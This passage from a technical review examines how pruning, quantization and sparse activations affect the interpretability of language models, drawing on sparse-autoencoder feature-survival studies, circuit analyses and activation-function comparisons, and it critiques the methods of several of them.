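Good scores after pruning are also limited evidence that the features have kept their meaning. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose feature directions or activation patterns stayed at or near random values. The best of these scored about as well as ordinary SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90), probing for concepts with single features (0.69 versus 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 versus 0.72). An SAE trained before pruning might likewise keep its scores on the pruned model without describing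 it correctly.

### Which features seem to survive

In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained separate SAEs on the original versions of Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and on versions with up to 60 percent of the weights removed, without retraining the models. They counted a feature as surviving if the SAE for the pruned model contained a feature with nearly the same direction.

Wanda preserved up to 3.7 times as many features as magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. More surprisingly, rare features survived much better than frequent ones. The table compares the fifth of Llama's features that were active least often with the fifth active most often.

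| Pruning of Llama 3.2 1B | Survival of rarest features | Survival of most frequent features |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |

The researchers divided the features into five groups by frequency and compared their survival rates. In 11 of 17 conditions, the rank correlation between frequency and survival was a perfect −1, meaning that survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. With only five groups, chance alone would produce this order in one condition out of 120, so the pattern is real in these SAEs. The researchers interpret it as implicit feature selection, in which pruning destroys generic features and preserves specialized ones. They advise developers to check frequent features before pruning.

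They also tested published SAEs for the Gemma models. After Wanda removed half of the models' weights, the SAEs left less than 2.5 percent of the variance unexplained, about twice as much as before pruning. This agrees with the other evidence that SAEs trained before pruning remain usable after Wanda, and it does not depend on comparing separately trained dictionaries.

### A shared random seed

The comparison of survival rates has a problem that the researchers do not list among their limitations. SAE training starts from random weights, determined by a number called the seed. When the researchers trained SAEs with different seeds, only about 1 to 4 percent of the features matched. It would be very strange if two SAEs for the same model shared so few features, while SAEs for the original and pruned models shared more than 90 percent of their rare features.

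The most likely explanation is that the SAEs for the original and pruned models started from the same seed. This is an inference from the published numbers, and could be wrong if the researchers used very different matching rules for the two comparisons. If it is right, many of the rare features may have matched because training had not moved them far from their shared starting point in either SAE.

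Training changes a feature's direction only through examples on which the feature is active, so a rare feature receives few updates. Suppose two SAEs start a feature in the same direction, and each then moves it independently until it has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with that starting direction. The two final directions will have a similarity of about $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, even if the SAEs have learned nothing in common. Researchers commonly count features as matching at 0.7 or above, so these two would match. If the SAEs used different seeds, the feature would start in two random directions, which in Gemma 3 1B's 1,152-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

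Korznikov and colleagues found that real SAEs can stay close to their starting points for surprisingly long. After 5 percent of training, one SAE for Gemma 2 2B explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end of training, but most of its feature directions had barely moved.

Experiments with different seeds also show the opposite relationship between frequency and stability. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares nine SAEs trained on the same small model. The most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine, while the rarest tended to appear in only one, although some fairly frequent features were also unique to one SAE. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. Features that almost never reappeared were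 active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for features that nearly always did. If rare features are normally the hardest to reproduce without pruning, it is hard to see why pruning would make them the easiest.

A match rate of 1 to 4 percent is also unusually low. Paulo and Belrose found that 42 percent of features matched between two SAEs for a small model and 30 percent for Llama 3 8B. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the average feature reappeared about 75 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose also found that the overlap grows with longer training, so the SAEs in the pruning experiment may have had too little training, which would have left their features even closer to the starting point.

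This problem has a precedent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They concluded that an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended on that shared seed.

Wanda's advantage over magnitude pruning is more credible than the finding that rare features survive better, because a shared seed would affect both pruning methods and the experiments with fixed SAEs produced the same ranking. Researchers could test the rare-feature finding by training several SAEs with new seeds on each pruned model and comparing their match rate with the rate between seeds on the original model. If rare features still survived better, the idea of implicit feature selection would have real support.

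### Survival and causal effect

The researchers also tested whether the surviving features have more effect on the model's predictions. They removed one feature at a time and measured how much the predictions changed, using KL divergence. In the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, the average divergence was 0.695 for features that survived and 0.696 for those that did not. The difference was at most 1.2 percent in all three models, both before and after pruning. They conclude that survival does not predict causal importance.

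These values are suspiciously similar, and suspiciously large for removing one feature out of 9,216. This may be because the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction before removing a feature, so that reconstruction error accounts for most of the change in every case. Their other figures are consistent with this. After Wanda removed 30 percent of the weights, the reconstruction error and the average effect of removing a feature both fell in the two Gemma models and both rose in Llama. The test therefore might not have detected a difference even if there was one.

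Gerasimov and colleagues removed many features at once and found that removing a set that recurred across seeds harmed next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many that did not. Their experiment did not involve pruning, but removing features in groups would also give a more informative test of which features matter after pruning.

### Simpler, or only undamaged

The best evidence that pruning simplifies a language model comes from how well new SAEs could reconstruct its activations. In Gemma 3 1B, the variance that the SAEs left unexplained fell from 37 to 24 percent after Wanda pruning removed 60 percent of the weights. The researchers suggest that pruning removes redundancy and makes the activations easier to decompose. In Llama, however, the unexplained variance rose from 36 to 38 percent after Wanda removed half of the weights, and to 49 percent after magnitude pruning.

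Activations can also become simpler because the model has lost information. A model that no longer distinguished French from Spanish would need fewer features, but this would hardly be progress in interpretability. This explanation is hard to rule out because even the unpruned Gemma 2 2B had a perplexity of 410 in this experiment, which the researchers attribute partly to the short passages they used. A convincing test, which none of these studies ran, would compare models that still perform equally well and check whether a given behaviour needs fewer neurons or connections after pruning.

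Pruning after training has not been shown to make a model easier to understand. In image networks, readability mostly stayed the same until accuracy began to fall. In language models, existing SAEs remain fairly useful after Wanda removes half of the weights, but interventions become less precise and the model may already be badly damaged. The language models were all dense and had at most 9 billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to large mixture-of-experts models. They also may not carry over to quantization, which changes weights in a different way. Training a model with mostly zero weights from the start might have a greater effect, because the model could organize its computation around the few connections it has.

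## Before-and-after studies of quantization

Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it to lower precision. As with pruning, researchers can study its effects by measuring a finished model before and after the change.

### How rounding works

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, gives it for $b$ bits as

$$\hat{w}_i = s \cdot \text{clip}\big(\text{round}(w_i/s),\, -2^{b-1},\, 2^{b-1}-1\big), \qquad s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

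where $s$ is the step between neighbouring values and the maximum covers all the weights that feed one output. The clip function keeps the rounded number within the range that $b$ bits can store.

At 4 bits, the largest whole number available is 7, so the step for the weights 0.9, −0.31 and 0.04 is 0.9/7, or about 0.129. Dividing by the step gives 7, −2.41 and 0.31, which round to 7, −2 and 0. The stored weights are therefore 0.9, −0.257 and 0. Any weight with a magnitude below half a step, or about 7 percent of the largest weight, rounds to 0. At 8 bits, the same weights become 0.9, −0.312 and 0.043.

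More careful methods reduce the damage. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate. This approximately minimizes the same perturbation energy that SparseGPT minimizes for pruning. AWQ rescales the weights with the strongest inputs before rounding, so they lose less precision.

These methods all round a model after training. Developers can also train with the rounding in place, so that the model makes its predictions with rounded weights while the training procedure updates a more precise copy. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) compares the two approaches on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and sparse activations. Rounding to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 1.3 points. Training with rounding for another 5 billion tokens restored the lost accuracy in the two smaller models and brought the largest within 0.5 points of its original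 accuracy. The same amount of extra training without rounding did not reliably help, so the models seem to have adapted to the rounding itself.

### Counting neurons before and after

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compares 16-bit models with their 8-bit and 4-bit versions. It covers Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two Qwen2.5 models and OPT-6.7B, and examines neurons in the first, middle and last layers.

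Rounding had little effect on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It also hardly changed the number of dead neurons, which are those whose activations stay close to zero on the whole dataset. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35 percent of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43 percent at 4 bits. A neuron has thousands of incoming weights, so it can easily stay active when some of them round to zero. But similar counts do not show that the same neurons are dead, or that the active ones still respond to the same things.

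They also counted salient neurons, defined as those with more than 80 percent of the strongest neuron's influence on a prediction. This test used yes-or-no questions from one dataset, BoolQ.

| Model | Salient neurons, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
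| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

The count rose after rounding in the two smallest models and fell in two of the three larger ones. Singh and Sajjad suggest that rounding adds noise in small models, so a prediction takes more neurons, and that in larger models it suppresses part of a richer, more distributed representation.

Five models are weak evidence for this conclusion, and one of them does not fit it. In Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, the count also rose more at 8 bits than at 4, although 4-bit rounding adds much more noise. The measure is also fragile, because a change in the strongest neuron moves the threshold for all the others.

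### One dictionary for two versions of a model

Duan examined features instead of neurons. The experiment used public SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B and applied each one, unchanged, to the full-precision model and to versions with simple rounding. All versions read the same text. If feature $j$ has activation $x_t$ on token $t$ before rounding and $y_t$ afterwards, its stability is the correlation

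$$c_j = \frac{\text{cov}(x, y)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(x)\,\text{var}(y)}}$$

where cov and var are the covariance and variance over all tokens. A feature whose activations all fell by half would still score 1. The score falls if the feature starts responding to different tokens, or if its relative strength on them changes.

Duan classed a feature as surviving if its score was above 0.9, degraded if it was from 0.5 to 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. Duan counted only features active on more than 0.1 percent of tokens, which left 5,688 of 32,768 for Pythia and 7,144 of 16,384 for Gemma.

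| Bits | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Pythia: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

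At 6 bits, nearly all the features that did not survive were degraded rather than damaged, and many were close to the threshold. The median Gemma feature scored 0.903, so a slightly lower cutoff would have made the survival rate much higher. For Pythia at 6 bits, survival was 80 percent with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44 percent with one of 0.95. The original label may well still fit a feature that scores 0.85.

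The choice of layer matters even more. The figures for Pythia come from layer 4, but at layer 2, 99.95 percent of the active features survived 6-bit rounding. Errors from earlier layers probably accumulate, as they seem to after pruning.

### What perplexity misses

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while 18.7 percent of its active features degraded. Duan concludes that good perplexity is not enough to show that a model's features are intact.

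The improvement appeared in all five text samples that Duan checked, but the model was not working normally. Its perplexity before rounding was 459, or 46 when each token had more context. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports 8.73 for the same model on the same text collection. Sathyanarayanan and Xu began every passage with the special token that normally starts Gemma's input, which Duan may have left out. A small improvement means little in a model that predicts text this badly, and the model's features may have been abnormal too.

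Pythia's perplexity was more normal and rose at every step. At 7 bits it rose by only 2.3 percent, but 13.7 percent of the features degraded. Results from both models therefore support the weaker claim that a small change in perplexity can accompany a noticeable change in features.

Tests of behaviour support the same conclusion. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the activations of four models to 4 bits with well-tuned settings. Perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent, while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10 to 23 percent. In three of the models, rounding removed 43 to 51 percent of the correct answers that no other model gave, but only 6 to 9 percent of those that every model gave.

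*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested whether 27 downloadable quantized models could define rare words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20 to 67 percent of their correct definitions, although they could usually still use the words in sentences. Most models above 3 billion parameters kept their definitions. Perplexity was a poor guide to the size of the loss. One model lost 4 percent of its definitions when its perplexity rose by 45 percent, while another lost 44 percent when its perplexity rose by 48 percent.

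### Which features survive

Duan used four statistics of the full-precision model to predict which features would survive 6-bit rounding, with an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. Peak activation was the best single predictor. In Gemma, 5 percent of the features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92 percent in the highest.

A simple model of noise explains this. If rounding adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to a feature with variance $v$, the correlation becomes

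$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/v}}$$

This stays above 0.9 as long as the noise variance is less than about 23 percent of the feature's variance. Weak features exceed that limit first.

The separate contributions of the four statistics are less certain. The statistics are a feature's rarity, the log of its mean activation, the log of its peak activation, and the log of the ratio of peak to mean. The last is exactly the log peak minus the log mean, so the regression cannot separate the effects of these three.

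Frequently active features were also more likely to degrade than rare ones. Researchers reported the same pattern after pruning, but a shared random seed may have caused it. Duan used one fixed SAE, so a shared seed cannot explain the pattern after quantization. This makes the pruning result somewhat more credible.

This need not conflict with the loss of rare words and facts, because Duan's "rare" features are much more common than the rare words in Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak's test. The typical rare word in that test occurs about once in 4.6 million words, so a feature specific to it would fall far below Duan's threshold of 0.1 percent of tokens.

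### The same features as pruning

Duan also pruned 16 to 18 percent of each model's weights by magnitude, to roughly match the perplexity of the 6-bit version. Pruning and quantization eliminated largely the same features, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.86 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma. The ranking of features by damage was also almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98 in both models.

In Gemma, rounding degraded 48.7 percent of the features and pruning degraded or damaged 61.4 percent, so the Jaccard overlap between the two sets could be at most 0.79. The measured overlap is close to that maximum, which means that nearly every feature that failed to survive rounding also failed to survive pruning.

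One possible reason is that rounding sets the smallest weights to zero, like the 0.04 in the example, and magnitude pruning removes the same weights. At 6 bits, this is probably only a small part of the explanation. If Gemma's weights follow a normal distribution, Duan's figures for the average rounding error imply that about 6 percent of them became zero, and those weights would account for only about 6 percent of the total squared error. At 4 bits, about 27 percent would become zero, so the effect could be larger.

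The size of the disturbance seems a better explanation. Under the same assumption, rounding and pruning each caused a squared error of about 0.2 percent of the weights' total squared size. Weak features may be vulnerable to any disturbance that large, which is close to Duan's interpretation. Adding random noise of the same size to the weights would test this. Sathyanarayanan and Xu ran a similar test on activations and found that random noise also removed mainly the facts that few models knew.

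### Harder to interpret, or only different

Quantization could make a model harder to understand, or it could mean that findings from the original model no longer apply to the quantized version. Duan's experiment tests only the second possibility, because the SAE learned its features from the full-precision model.

Suppose rounding turned every feature's direction by 30 degrees. The old SAE would fit the rounded model poorly, but a new SAE might find features as readable as before. To test readability, researchers would need to train several SAEs on each version of the model and compare how well people or models could describe the features. Gupte and colleagues did part of this for pruning by retraining an SAE on the pruned model.

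The counts of salient neurons come somewhat closer to measuring readability, since Singh and Sajjad analysed each version of a model separately. If a prediction relied on fewer neurons, there would be less to explain. But the counts rose in some cases and fell in others, and they do not show whether any neuron became easier to describe.

Researchers can also ask a model to explain its own answers. In a user study for *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), 48 people found the explanations from full-precision models more trustworthy and coherent than those from quantized ones. After quantization, the explanations' measured faithfulness fell by at most 3.9 percent on average. These results concern the text a model writes about itself, which may not reflect its internal computation.

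Transfer matters most when a developer audits the full-precision model and then releases a rounded version. Duan did not test whether steering or removing a feature still has the same effect after rounding, so it is unclear how many of the degraded features would mislead an auditor.

### Circuits after better rounding

Duan used simple rounding on small models, while developers who release 4-bit models usually choose better methods. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B after GPTQ, and checked their results with AWQ and other models. They selected facts that the full-precision model recalled correctly and the 4-bit version got wrong, then copied activations from the full-precision model into the 4-bit version.

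At 4 bits, copying the early-layer activations at the last token of the subject largely restored the right answer. That position also matters in the full-precision model. At 2 bits, the same repair had no effect. The most active 1 percent of neurons had a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.1 with the most active 1 percent in the original model, and more than 30 percent of the inputs to the neurons' gates had changed sign.

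A map of which layers and tokens matter for a fact will therefore probably still be useful at 4 bits, but not at 2. This test is coarser than Duan's. The output of the 4-bit feed-forward layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original, so many individual features could have changed.

A quantized model can still give the correct answer but rely on different parts to produce it. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) took ten attention heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve a name from earlier in the prompt and rounded them to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings to make the damage visible. The heads' direct contribution to the model's preference for the right name fell by 1.70 logits (units of the model's raw output score), but the preference fell by only 0.54. Other parts of the model offset the rest of the loss, partly because some heads that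 normally suppress the retrieved name did so less.

Larger models compensated less. When the researchers disabled enough heads to remove 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model recovered fully, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. Weaker compensation hurts the larger model's accuracy, but it may make the effects of rounding easier to trace because fewer other parts change their behaviour.

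Researchers can also use circuits to decide which weights to round. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) keeps the small fraction of weights that matter most for a task in 16-bit precision. This nearly doubled the scores of 2-bit models on school mathematics problems, which suggests that much of the damage at 2 bits comes from rounding relatively few weights.

### Outlier activations

Activations are harder to round than weights, because a few entries are often far larger than the rest. If all the entries for a token share one step size, the largest entry determines it, and most of the others round to zero. In mixture-of-experts models, super experts produce some of these large entries.

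Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured the effect of quantization on the neuron activations, which are the input to $W_{\text{down}}$. At 4 bits, 93 to 98 percent of the values became zero. The deleted values had carried 19 to 31 percent of the signal's energy, and the models could no longer predict text properly, which limits what a researcher could gain from having so few active neurons.

The usual remedy is to rotate the activation vector before rounding. For an orthogonal matrix $H$,

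$$Wx = (WH^{\top})(Hx)$$

so the rotation does not change the layer's output, but it spreads each large entry over the whole vector. After a full rotation, only 19 to 22 percent of the values rounded to zero, and they carried about 0.5 percent of the energy. The rounded numbers are then mixtures of many neurons, so a researcher has to reverse the rotation before examining individual ones.

The researchers also looked at SAE features after rounding the residual stream at one layer without rotating it. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the features' total activation by about 2.3 percent, while random noise of the same size raised it by about 2.2 percent. Rounding therefore removes part of the signal, unlike random noise.

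Restoring the most damaged features to their original values reversed most of the increase in perplexity, more than restoring random features did. This is closer to a causal test than Duan's correlations. However, the most damaged features were largely the most active ones, so restoring them may have helped just because they were strong. A strong feature can lose more activation in absolute terms and still keep a high correlation.

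With rotation, the damage to one ability was concentrated in a group of attention heads rather than in any single one. The researchers gave three models a list of keys and values and asked for the value that matched a key. Restoring 30 heads, out of 448 to 1,152 per model, recovered 59 to 74 percent of the lost performance. Of the 12 leading heads in each model, at most two had a measurable effect when restored alone, so testing heads one at a time would have missed most of the damage.

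### Models trained in low precision

The transfer problem largely disappears for a model such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained with 4-bit weights from fine-tuning onwards. Researchers can train an SAE directly on the low-precision model that people use.

A model trained at low precision could be easier or harder to interpret than a full-precision one. Training might strengthen the important features until they are much larger than the rounding noise, which would make them easier to detect. It might also store the same information in several places to protect against errors, which would make circuits larger. Researchers could test this by training two small models from the same starting weights and on the same data, one at 16 bits and one at 4, and then comparing several SAEs for each.

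## Sparse activations and the readability of neurons

Simple 4-bit rounding sets most neuron activations to zero but ruins the model. Some models have mostly zero activations after ordinary training and still work well. If only a few neurons are active on each token, one might expect each to have a narrower function.

### Exact zeros and near zeros

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, treat the common activation functions as versions of one formula:

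$$f(x) = x\,\sigma(\beta x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives SiLU, also called Swish, and $\beta = 1.7$ approximates GELU. As $\beta$ grows, the function approaches ReLU. For an input of −1, SiLU returns −0.27, the GELU approximation returns −0.15 and ReLU returns 0. SwiGLU multiplies the SiLU output by a second number, so its result is almost never exactly zero either.

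In OPT-6.7B, an older ReLU model, about 97 percent of neuron activations are zero. Skipping the columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ that correspond to these zeros reduces the work per token from 6.6 to 4.5 billion operations. The model still has to compute every neuron's input to find out which neurons are inactive, which limits the saving.

A gated network can save more computation if its gate uses ReLU, because it can skip a neuron's entries in both $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ when that neuron's gate is zero. If 99 percent of the gate values were zero, the work would fall to about 34 percent, because the network would still use the whole gate matrix but only 1 percent of the other two.

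### Natural sparsity and its return

Activations in ReLU transformers become sparse during training even when nothing in the training encourages sparsity. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) found that about half of the activations in the language model T5-Base were nonzero before training and about 3 percent afterwards, or roughly 92 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. Few neurons went unused. In the first layer, every neuron was active on some tokens, but 93.5 percent were active on less than a tenth of tokens.

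Li and colleagues also trained image transformers on random labels and on images of random pixels, and the activations still became sparse. Random pixels contain no objects or textures to detect, so sparsity alone is not evidence that neurons match concepts.

Exact zeros mostly disappeared when developers switched from ReLU to smoother activation functions for slightly better accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced these functions with ReLU in two pretrained models and trained them on another 30 billion tokens. The share of zeros rose from 1 to 94 percent in Falcon 7B and from 0 to 62 percent in Llama 7B, while average accuracy fell by 1.6 and 1.3 points. The distribution of the values entering the activation function barely changed, which suggests that most neurons kept responding to the same things and that ReLU mainly removed their weak outputs. If so, measured sparsity can rise sharply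 without making the neurons any easier to interpret.

*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces TEAL, a method that needs no retraining. TEAL chooses a threshold $t_p$ so that a share $p$ of activations have magnitude at most $t_p$, then sets those activations to zero. Such methods can work on current models because, as *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes, these models are effectively sparse even though their design doesn't require it.

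Newer research builds sparsity into training. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used part of each input vector to predict which neurons would matter and kept about 8 percent of them. Together with sparse attention, this reduced computation by a factor of 2.5 and made text generation up to 1.79 times as fast on ordinary processors. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) used ReLU gates and a penalty on the size of activations to make more than 99 percent of activations zero. The resulting models ran up to 20.5 percent faster, much less than the reduction in arithmetic would suggest, because graphics processors are designed for dense multiplication. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) made pretraining 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast with sparse weights and activations, but its method ends with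 ordinary dense training, which could undo any effect on the neurons.

Some released models also have activations that are exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7 percent of feed-forward activations are zero in Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU. But smooth functions remain common. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) lists SwiGLU for Llama 3.2, GELU for Gemma 3 and Swish for Qwen 3. *Training nGPT* (2026) gives a practical reason to use a smooth function. SwiGLU ran up to 5 percent slower than squared ReLU but reached about 1 percent lower loss, an improvement the paper estimates could speed up pretraining by 20 to 25 percent.

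### A rare neuron with three meanings

Suppose a neuron is active on 10,000 of a million tokens, or 1 percent, for three unrelated reasons.

| What activates the neuron | Tokens | Typical activation |
|---|---|---|
| Years in legal citations | 5,000 | 1 |
| Quantities in recipes | 3,000 | 2 |
| Portuguese verb endings | 2,000 | 6 |

If we know only that the neuron is active, the best guess is a legal citation, which would be right half the time. The 20 strongest examples would probably all be Portuguese verbs, so they would be misleading, as an expert's strongest examples can be. The low activation rate limits how common the three causes can be in total, but not how many causes there are.

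Rarity may even encourage this kind of sharing, as it did in the toy models. If citations and recipe quantities occurred independently, they would coincide on only about 15 tokens in a million.

Suppose a developer sets every activation below 4 to zero. The neuron is then active on 0.2 percent of tokens and has one meaning. But the model has lost 8,000 activations it may have been using, so it must either do without that information or represent it elsewhere. Anthropic encountered this problem when it designed an activation function to make neurons easier to read.

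### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive weights that add up to one. Each value is then multiplied by its weight, so large values suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron keeps most of its strength, since (4, 0, 0, 0) stays close to (4, 0, 0, 0), while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This encourages the model to give each feature its own neuron. It does not save computation, because the small values are not exactly zero and the softmax adds a little work.

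Used alone, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU, which subtracts the average of the values and divides by their standard deviation. They compared SoLU models with ordinary models of the same size, from 1 to 64 layers. Human raters, who did not know which model a neuron came from, spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons per model. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations.

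In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share of neurons from about 35 to 60 percent. In the 64-layer model, which had about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33 to 42 percent. With 60 neurons sampled from each model, that 9-point increase is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the baseline and the SoLU model, so SoLU was probably not responsible for the whole gain.

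The researchers also suspected that LayerNorm let the model hide features. For example, SoLU turns the strong pattern (4, 0, 4, 0) into about (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0) and the weak pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) into about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0), but LayerNorm turns both into (1, −1, 1, −1). A researcher who looks at the neurons before LayerNorm could dismiss the weak pattern as negligible, even though the next layer receives it at the same strength as the strong one.

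One researcher checked this on a neuron for the words "left" and "right" by sorting about a thousand examples. After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and the researcher knew which examples were which, but the difference was striking. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement but warned that the hidden features might be harder to study than in an ordinary model.

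They later became more pessimistic about their measure too, because it relied on the strongest activations. This matters especially for SoLU, which directly favors large, clean activations. The rise from 35 to 60 percent is therefore better evidence about the neurons' strongest responses than about their overall meaning.

### A matched comparison in a small model

The best test of how efficiency-driven sparsity affects the readability of neurons would compare two models with the same training data and similar accuracy, only one of which used sparse activations to save computation. The Spark Transformer and Gemma 2 would be a good pair, since You and colleagues trained the Spark Transformer with Gemma 2's recipe and closely matched its quality. They compared the two models on quality and speed. I found no study that compares the readability of neurons in such a pair, although one may exist.

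The closest substitute is a set of small five-layer models that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained on simple children's stories (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026). All the models used the same random seed and the same data in the same order. In the main sparse model, only the 8 most active of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could contribute to the output.

Each model's score is based on 100 of its neurons. A language model described each neuron and then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active on new examples. Guessing would score 0.5.

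| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense, same prediction loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Width helped somewhat, but the limit on active neurons helped much more. The dense models also used ReLU, so many of their neurons were probably inactive on any given token. If so, making neurons readable took a much stricter limit than the sparsity ReLU produces on its own. Unlike SoLU, the limit sets the neurons it excludes to exactly zero, so no later step can restore them.

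Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense network of 1,024 neurons to imitate one sparse layer. Each dense neuron drew 80 percent of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined four unrelated functions, including predicting body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon". This is a real case of the mixing in the three-meaning example, and it appeared when the dense network had to do the sparse layer's work with an eighth as many neurons.

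However, the sparse model's feed-forward layers need about four times as many multiplications as those of the dense model with the same loss, because the sparse model computes all 8,192 neuron inputs before choosing eight. A design meant to save compute would use fewer neurons or a predictor that needs little compute, and would probably allow many more active neurons per token. The Spark Transformer keeps 8 percent of its neurons active, compared with 0.1 percent here. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain at 8 percent, or in a model trained on more than children's stories.

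### Small circuits in a dense model

People who argue that sparse models are easier to interpret usually assume that dense ones are very hard to read neuron by neuron. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) wrote that features usually combine many neurons, so tracing them can produce intractably large circuits. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense SwiGLU model.

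They made two changes to the usual method. First, they used the neuron activations $h$ instead of the feed-forward network's output, which earlier comparisons had called neurons. The activation function acts on each entry of $h$ separately, which encourages features to line up with individual entries, whereas the output has no preferred directions. This change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller.

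The second change was to use an attribution method called RelP. To study subject-verb agreement, the researchers took pairs of inputs such as "The parents" ($x$) and "The parent" ($x'$), and measured $m$, the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The importance of neuron $v$ is

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

If a neuron's activation is 3 for the plural and 1 for the singular, and each unit of activation raises $m$ by 0.2, its score is 0.4. Ordinary derivatives in a deep network are noisy, so RelP calculates them in a simplified copy of the model, which holds the attention weights, the normalization factors and the sigmoid part of each SiLU at their values for that input. Where the model multiplies two signals, RelP also halves the derivative to avoid counting the same effect twice. RelP needs one backward pass, while the older method,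 integrated gradients, used ten.

Arora and colleagues then tested the chosen neurons in the original model by setting all the others to their average activation. About 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and according to the paper's summary, about 100 are enough to control it. The circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features, and finding them did not require training an SAE.

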